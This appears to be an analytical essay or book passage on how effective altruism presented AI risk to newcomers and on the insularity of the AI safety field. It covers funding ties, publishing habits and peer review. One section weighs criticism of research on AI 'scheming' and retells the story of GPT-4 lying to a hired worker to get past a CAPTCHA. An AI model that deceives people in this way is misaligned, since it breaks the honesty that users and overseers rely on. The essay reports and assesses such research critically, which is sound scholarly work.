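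Gleiberman watched the movement's online discussions for four years without taking part, and analysed 4,836 texts by its members and organisations. She found that the same phrases meant different things to different audiences. Newcomers understood helping people "impartially" as caring about children in distant countries as much as those nearby, while the movement's core understood it as caring about people who might live millions of years from now. She calls this shared vocabulary a "credibility bridge" because it let recruits move from one cause to the other in small steps, each of which seemed to follow from the last.

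Her best evidence is what insiders wrote to one another. In 2011 a student noticed that the organisation that became 80,000 Hours always talked about "lives saved". A pseudonymous leader of Giving What We Can, one of the movement's charities, replied that this was exactly right and that the organisation should "let hardcore members hear about x-risk". In 2015 Yudkowsky wrote that "sending money to Africa" had to be the movement's public face and that mentioning AI there was "shooting yourself in the foot". The same year the blogger Scott Alexander, who supported work on AI risk, thought fellow supporters should be "kind of quiet about it" in public.

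Salon (2022) had made a similar charge. It cited the philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of the movement, who described how early members came to see the importance of good marketing and spent more time choosing names. This is weaker evidence, because an organisation can choose an appealing name without misleading anyone.

Some members felt the movement had tricked them, while others did not mind. One, who joined because of the poverty charities and took several years to accept the arguments about the far future, "never felt duped". Jan Kulveit, who agreed with the core's priorities, was still uneasy about the contrast and said it was a little like "a conspiracy or a church". The blogger Ozy Brennan asked members to name the cause they really thought best, and complained about people who wrote introductory articles about poverty but gave only to MIRI.

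Defenders can reply that the movement's central idea was always broad. People who agree on doing as much good as possible will support different causes if they disagree about whether anyone can influence the distant future, so speakers could sincerely use poverty as an example. Many people also changed their minds as they learned more, which is the aim of honest persuasion. The core's views were also easy to find. Gleiberman herself describes them as "hidden in plain sight", and 80,000 Hours has listed AI among the world's most pressing problems since 2016.

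Gleiberman's definitions also help her thesis. She treats people who believe that effective altruism is mainly about poverty as casual supporters outside the core, which makes it less surprising that the core cared about something else. She recognises that some deeply involved members still put poverty first, and she does not doubt that the others sincerely believed they were doing good. She conducted no interviews because she thought members would be less candid with a researcher than with one another, and she did not measure how many recruits felt misled.

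Her evidence shows that several influential people deliberately kept AI out of the movement's introductions, but not that the concern for poverty was a pretence. People who cared about both causes were choosing what to stress when they talked about poverty. For somebody like Yudkowsky, who wrote in 2013 that the rest of the movement mattered only as a way of bringing people to existential risk, it was much closer to deception. The movement's advice to local groups later warned that using only the less controversial examples could feel like a "bait and switch", so speakers should mention AI as well.

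The two messages misled even the movement's best-known supporter. Peter Singer, whose arguments about poverty had inspired many members, apparently regarded their interest in AI as a thought experiment rather than a cause they endorsed. By 2019 he was publicly expressing alarm about it. Academic critics made the same mistake. For about ten years, most of them argued about whether the movement relied too much on randomised trials and neglected politics. They paid much less attention to the case for working on AI, which the movement's leaders increasingly considered the most important cause.

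## Insularity: the cost in quality of judgement

For years, few academic critics of effective altruism looked for mistakes in its case for working on AI. A field that outsiders don't examine has to find its own mistakes. That is harder if the field is insular, meaning it relies on its own members for training, funding, publication and review.

Most published criticism of this kind dates from after 2020 and concerns AI safety, the research field that grew out of the early community's work on AI. It is better evidence of what the community became than of how its members reasoned in 2010.

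### Checking how well a field reasons

Nobody can tell yet whether a field's conclusions about superintelligence are right, but outsiders can check how its members reach them. They can see whether members find and correct errors, answer critics, and change something when the critics are right. They can ask whether people who agree with one another have different teachers, employers and funders. They can also look for the assumptions behind a conclusion, which writers should state so that a reader who rejects an assumption knows what else to reject.

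A field can pass all these checks and still be wrong. Insiders are often best at finding mistakes because they know the subject, but they do worse when they share a blind spot. Suppose that each of three reviewers finds half of all errors. If they work independently, one error in eight gets past all three. Now suppose that they learned the subject from the same books, so all three miss the same 40% of errors, and each independently finds five-sixths of the rest. Each reviewer still finds half of the errors, but just over 40% get past all three, and adding more reviewers like them barely helps. Replacing one of them with an outsider who finds only 30% of errors, both inside and outside the blind spot, cuts the share that everyone misses to about 29%.

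### Values and risk analysis

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) examine the most influential writing on existential risk and compare its methods with those of climate science and disaster research. They call the dominant outlook the "Techno-Utopian Approach". It combines transhumanism with two views from moral philosophy. Total utilitarianism aims to maximise total well-being, including by creating more happy people. Strong longtermism holds that the best choice is often the one with the best expected effect on the distant future.

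Cremer and Kemp read Bostrom's definition as implying that a future in which people live fairly and sustainably for a billion years without major new technology would be an existential catastrophe. They doubt that many people would agree. Even among philosophers, fewer than a quarter in one survey identified with consequentialism, the family of views that includes utilitarianism. Cremer and Kemp accept that an unpopular view can be correct, but they think it is risky to let one group decide which dangers count based on its own values.

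Cremer and Kemp's charge that the field hides its moral assumptions fits some writers better than others. Bostrom wrote openly about posthumanity, and they credit him for his transparency. The philosopher Toby Ord later defined an existential risk as a threat to "humanity's long-term potential", which almost anyone can accept because it leaves "potential" undefined. Yet the last chapter of Ord's book describes that potential largely as transhumanist expansion into space. The vaguer wording is more presentable and gives critics less to disagree with. There is no evidence that Ord chose it for that reason, and Cremer and Kemp say that writers can introduce such assumptions without noticing.

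They also think the field lags behind established risk analysis. Disaster researchers study a hazard, such as a volcanic eruption, together with people's exposure to it, their vulnerability, and the dangers created by the response to it. Existential risk researchers tend to list hazards and ask whether each could kill everyone.

Counting only the people a disaster kills directly can put risks in the wrong order. Suppose a huge eruption has a 0.1% chance of happening this century and would kill half of humanity, while a smaller one has a 10% chance and would directly kill one person in 10,000. The expected losses are 0.05% and 0.001% of humanity, so the huge eruption looks fifty times worse. But if the smaller one also cut trade routes that people need for food, bringing total deaths to 1% of humanity, its expected loss would be 0.1%, twice that of the huge one.

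A researcher who cares mainly about extinction can reply that humanity would survive both eruptions. Cremer and Kemp answer that nobody understands societies well enough to say which catastrophes could eventually lead to extinction. They warn that a field looking for a single hazard that kills everyone "will end up writing science fiction". In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2025) review the unstated assumptions behind claims of existential risk from AI. They similarly recommend paying less attention to the worst imaginable outcome and more to how societies use AI.

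In 2018, other researchers had already proposed studying vulnerability and exposure. By May 2021 their paper had 24 citations, while two of Bostrom's had 1,046 between them. Cremer and Kemp call the comparison imperfect, and it is, because Bostrom's papers were much older. Still, it suggests that the alternative had not caught on.

Cremer's separate essay *How effective altruists ignored risk* (2023) describes how effective altruists treated critics. People who pointed out that personal connections and a party line were shaping the movement's ideas met with praise, agreement and "a refusal to do much about it". This is one critic's account, and the problem it describes is inaction rather than censorship. The movement could say that it welcomed criticism, but a critic who had found a real error would have had no more effect than one who was ignored.

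### How the field passes on its beliefs

Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton studied how people enter AI safety and what they do there. Their 2024 paper covers career advice and web forums, forecasts about AI, research papers and prize competitions. In a talk abstract published by Princeton's centre for technology policy (CITP), they argue that these practices reinforce one another.

Ahmed said in *Episode 101* of the philosophy podcast Overthink that the team began with the FTX Future Fund, a large grant-maker that closed after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt in 2022. They found that newcomers often came from computer science, mathematics, physics or philosophy, and read the same few books, including *Superintelligence*. The community had its own charities, think tanks and polling organisations. Its members posted research on forums without peer review, and others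 quickly built on it.

A student could learn about AI risk from a campus group, get career advice from a related charity, and write papers for readers who had followed the same path. Forecasts can make the work seem urgent at each step, and prizes can reward people for answering questions the community already considers important.

But economists also have standard textbooks, career advisers and prizes, and Ahmed's team did not study another field for comparison. Their research shows how the community's beliefs could survive without being true, but it doesn't show that those beliefs are false.

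At least one of the prizes, Open Philanthropy's 2023 essay contest on AI, was meant to counteract this. Its organiser, Schukraft, called it "one small push against groupthink" but expected most entries to come from people with the same basic worldview. One essay that did well went against the field's expectations, arguing from interest rates that investors did not expect AI to transform the world soon. People who expected to be rich or dead in a few years would save less, which would push rates up, and rates were not that high. In the comments on *Announcing the winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, a reader who had already written a rebuttal asked why the judges had rated the essay so highly.

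### Shared funders and missing papers

Many AI safety organisations depend on the same donors. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports that Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on advanced AI. The article, which criticises the field's funding, discloses that Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder.

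Personal ties overlap with financial ones. In one podcast episode (transcribed by Podchaser), 80,000 Hours told listeners that Open Philanthropy was its biggest supporter and that its guest, Karnofsky, was married to the president of an AI company (Daniela Amodei of Anthropic). Such disclosures help listeners allow for possible bias, but they don't provide an independent opinion.

Transformer's sources generally thought people handled these conflicts in good faith. But researchers can see which projects win grants, even if nobody tells them what to conclude. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called a surge of interest in one method of studying AI systems' inner workings "misguided" and blamed it partly on Anthropic's leaders and associated grant-makers. University researchers in a neighbouring field complained that newcomers to this work took little part in academic conferences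 and kept reinventing existing methods. Referees who knew those methods could have pointed them out.

David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, wrote on LessWrong in 2023 that when he asked AI safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual machine learning venues, they tended to give three reasons: they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, they didn't know how to write machine learning papers, and they were too busy and didn't want to write them.

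The first reason comes close to defining insularity. It assumes that the researchers already know who could find their mistakes, but someone they have never thought to ask might spot an error they all share. Krueger's list is one person's summary, and people whose papers had been rejected might not have wanted to say so.

### The ape-language comparison

In the 1960s and 1970s, psychologists tried to teach apes sign language. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs, and when she first saw a swan she signed "water bird". The researchers, some of whom raised the animals like their own children, wrote down the most impressive signs but did not work out how often such combinations would occur by chance.

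Herbert Terrace of Columbia University initially believed that apes could learn language, and he raised a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky. But when he recorded Nim's sessions with his trainers and tallied what happened, he found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. Nim's longest "sentence" was a string of repeated requests for an orange. After Terrace published these results, funding for ape language research collapsed.

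In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) see similar mistakes in research on AI "scheming", where a system secretly pursues goals its makers don't want. They work at the UK government's AI Security Institute and take the danger seriously, but they think many of the studies published by mid-2025 relied on anecdotes, lacked a proper comparison, didn't make clear what would count as scheming, and described machines as if they had human intentions.

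According to a well-known story, the AI model GPT-4 hired a human worker and lied to get help with a CAPTCHA. People who repeat it seldom mention that a researcher suggested the hiring website and did the browsing for the model.

Summerfield and colleagues suspect part of the cause is social. Most of the papers came from a small, overlapping set of authors in a "tight-knit community" that already expected very powerful AI soon, so there was a risk of groupthink. As far as they could tell, none of the main studies they cited as evidence of scheming had been formally peer reviewed.

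Their criticism of the methods is stronger than this explanation, because anyone can check whether a study included a proper comparison, but the critics did not test whether outsiders' studies were better. The history of ape research also partly counts against the explanation. The ape researchers were not outsiders, and the Gardners, who raised Washoe, published in *Science*. Terrace, who exposed the error, was an enthusiast from inside the field. He found it by recording and counting, which insular researchers can also do.

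Summerfield and colleagues concede that AI systems, unlike chimpanzees, are improving quickly. A premature claim about scheming could therefore become true of a later system. They reject the argument that researchers should accept weaker evidence because scheming could be disastrous, although the principle of inductive risk supports that argument. In their view, letting the stakes affect how researchers assess evidence can lead to groupthink, and work that isn't credible harms the whole field. A single example can still be enough for some purposes, such as refuting a claim that a system never behaves in a certain way.

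A researcher who had worked on several of the papers in question publicly welcomed this criticism and agreed that claims about how often AI misbehaves need proper comparisons, but defended describing machines in terms of beliefs and goals.

### In defence of the forums

Defenders of the field can say that people who couldn't get university posts had little choice but to work elsewhere. Krueger told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed the subject as "very fringe". Journals were not entirely closed to the field, though, since FHI had published in them from the start.

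Peer review is also slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the research group Apollo, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which in this field is "like three years in the rest of the world". Some overworked reviewers now use ChatGPT to do their reviews, a practice common enough that a leading conference has condemned it. Machine learning researchers of every kind post papers online before review, so AI safety is not unusual in self-publishing.

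Academic publications may have blind spots of their own. Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, quotes the editors of the journal issue that included Ahmed's paper, who argue that the power and wealth of "a small cohort of industrialists" limit what researchers can say in mainstream computer science publications. If so, a safety researcher who switched to those publications would have new reviewers, but they might not be disinterested.

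Forums can also be more open than journals, whose referees usually work in private. Karnofsky's critique of the Singularity Institute appeared on LessWrong, where anyone could read it and the replies. But the AI Alignment Forum admits only authors whom existing members trust, and its moderators say that working on AI alignment professionally is not enough. Even on an open forum, hundreds of commenters who have read the same books may share a blind spot, like the reviewers in the invented example.

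Established scientists can be just as insular. The biologists' 1975 safety meeting at Asilomar is a popular model of responsible science. Sundaram (2023), in *Existential Risk and Science Governance*, notes that about 150 molecular biologists attended, with a handful of lawyers and one bioethicist. The agenda left out biological warfare and gene therapy.

### Cults, ideologies and the meaning of "AI safety"

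Some criticism of insularity is itself boundary-work. Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI systems at Harvard, compared academics' suspicion of the field to suspicion of someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". Ahmed said on Overthink that many researchers consider the field's work "pseudo scientific" and fear-mongering.

One way to judge such criticism is by what would answer it. Researchers could answer Summerfield and colleagues with a better experiment, but no experiment can answer the complaint that the person running it belongs to a religion. The label "Techno-Utopian Approach" is between these two cases. It stands for three specific beliefs that people can debate, but Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that not every publication they have in mind supports all three, so a reader could easily attribute one writer's views to another.

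AI safety researchers also separate their field from research on harms such as biased software and invasions of privacy. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue against this division. They would count as AI safety any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, whereas many safety organisations use the term mainly for work on catastrophes that future systems might cause.

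Critics of a narrow definition of the field make two main arguments. The first is that the harms are connected. A language model can produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because both were in the text it learned from. The second is that a narrow definition excludes people who could help. Two teams might run similar experiments on today's systems, but only the team that already fears a catastrophe is likely to present its results as a way to control future systems. If funders and conferences reward that claim, they are choosing researchers partly for their beliefs.

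Someone worried about extinction might object that a broader field would neglect it. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that funders should choose projects by how much harm they would prevent, so work on catastrophes would keep its priority if it deserved to. But the two sides disagree about how much harm each project would prevent. A funder who gives great weight to future generations will rank the projects differently from one who doubts that superintelligence is possible. Putting them in the same field won't settle their disagreement, though they would at least have to state their assumptions to each other.

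AI safety and AI ethics researchers both work mostly within their own group. Roytburg and Miller, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, analysed 6,442 conference papers on AI safety or ethics from 2020 to 2025. They found that about 83% of collaborations were between researchers on the same side, and that 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between the two sides.

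These figures depend on sorting papers by keywords. Just over half of the authors with at least two papers had used terms from both fields, so the gap may be narrower than the headline figure suggests. But the study left out preprints and forum posts, where the most insular work probably appears.

### Where the insularity came from

Credibility management might have made the community more insular, but so might earlier exclusion by academics, or friendship and shared funding. These explanations make different predictions:

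| Explanation | What it predicts | What the record shows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Credibility management | The institutes that cared most about their reputation were the most closed | FHI, under strong academic pressure, had outside referees and outsiders on its appointment panels. The Singularity Institute mostly published its own work |
| Exclusion | Insularity faded once universities accepted the subject | Universities became more welcoming, but many researchers still published elsewhere |
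| Friendship and funding | Insularity followed personal and financial ties and outlasted the exclusion | Shared donors, offices and social circles remained after the subject became popular |

Seeking university posts and outside endorsers reduced insularity to some extent, because it put the community's work in front of people who could reject it. But MIRI later became more closed when it decided in 2018 to keep most of its research private, just as it was paying less attention to its image.

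Some kinds of credibility management protect a field from criticism. When researchers soften their claims, outsiders examine the wrong argument. A prestigious name can also add respectability without scrutiny, because a famous adviser can lend a name to an institute without reading its work, whereas a referee has to read a paper before accepting it.

Exclusion helps explain how the community began, but not why it stayed insular for so long. None of the reasons Krueger heard in 2023 was that journals had turned people away. By late 2025, according to Transformer, safety was a "super, super hot topic" among computer science students, and applications to MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, had risen about twentyfold in three years. People may have kept habits they formed when they had nowhere else to publish, even though they no longer needed them.

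Friendship and funding explain insularity better in these later years than in the early ones. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had been choosing people for a new team, told Transformer that it was "just so much easier" to take someone he already knew. Funding is a poor explanation for the early years because there was so little of it. Friendship is a better one, since several founders had met through the same mailing lists and conferences.

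Urgency may also discourage some researchers from publishing in journals. A researcher who expects human-level AI within two years has little reason to wait for a journal. If urgency matters much, researchers who expect AI to take longer should publish more in academic venues. Comparing researchers' forecasts with their publication records could test this.
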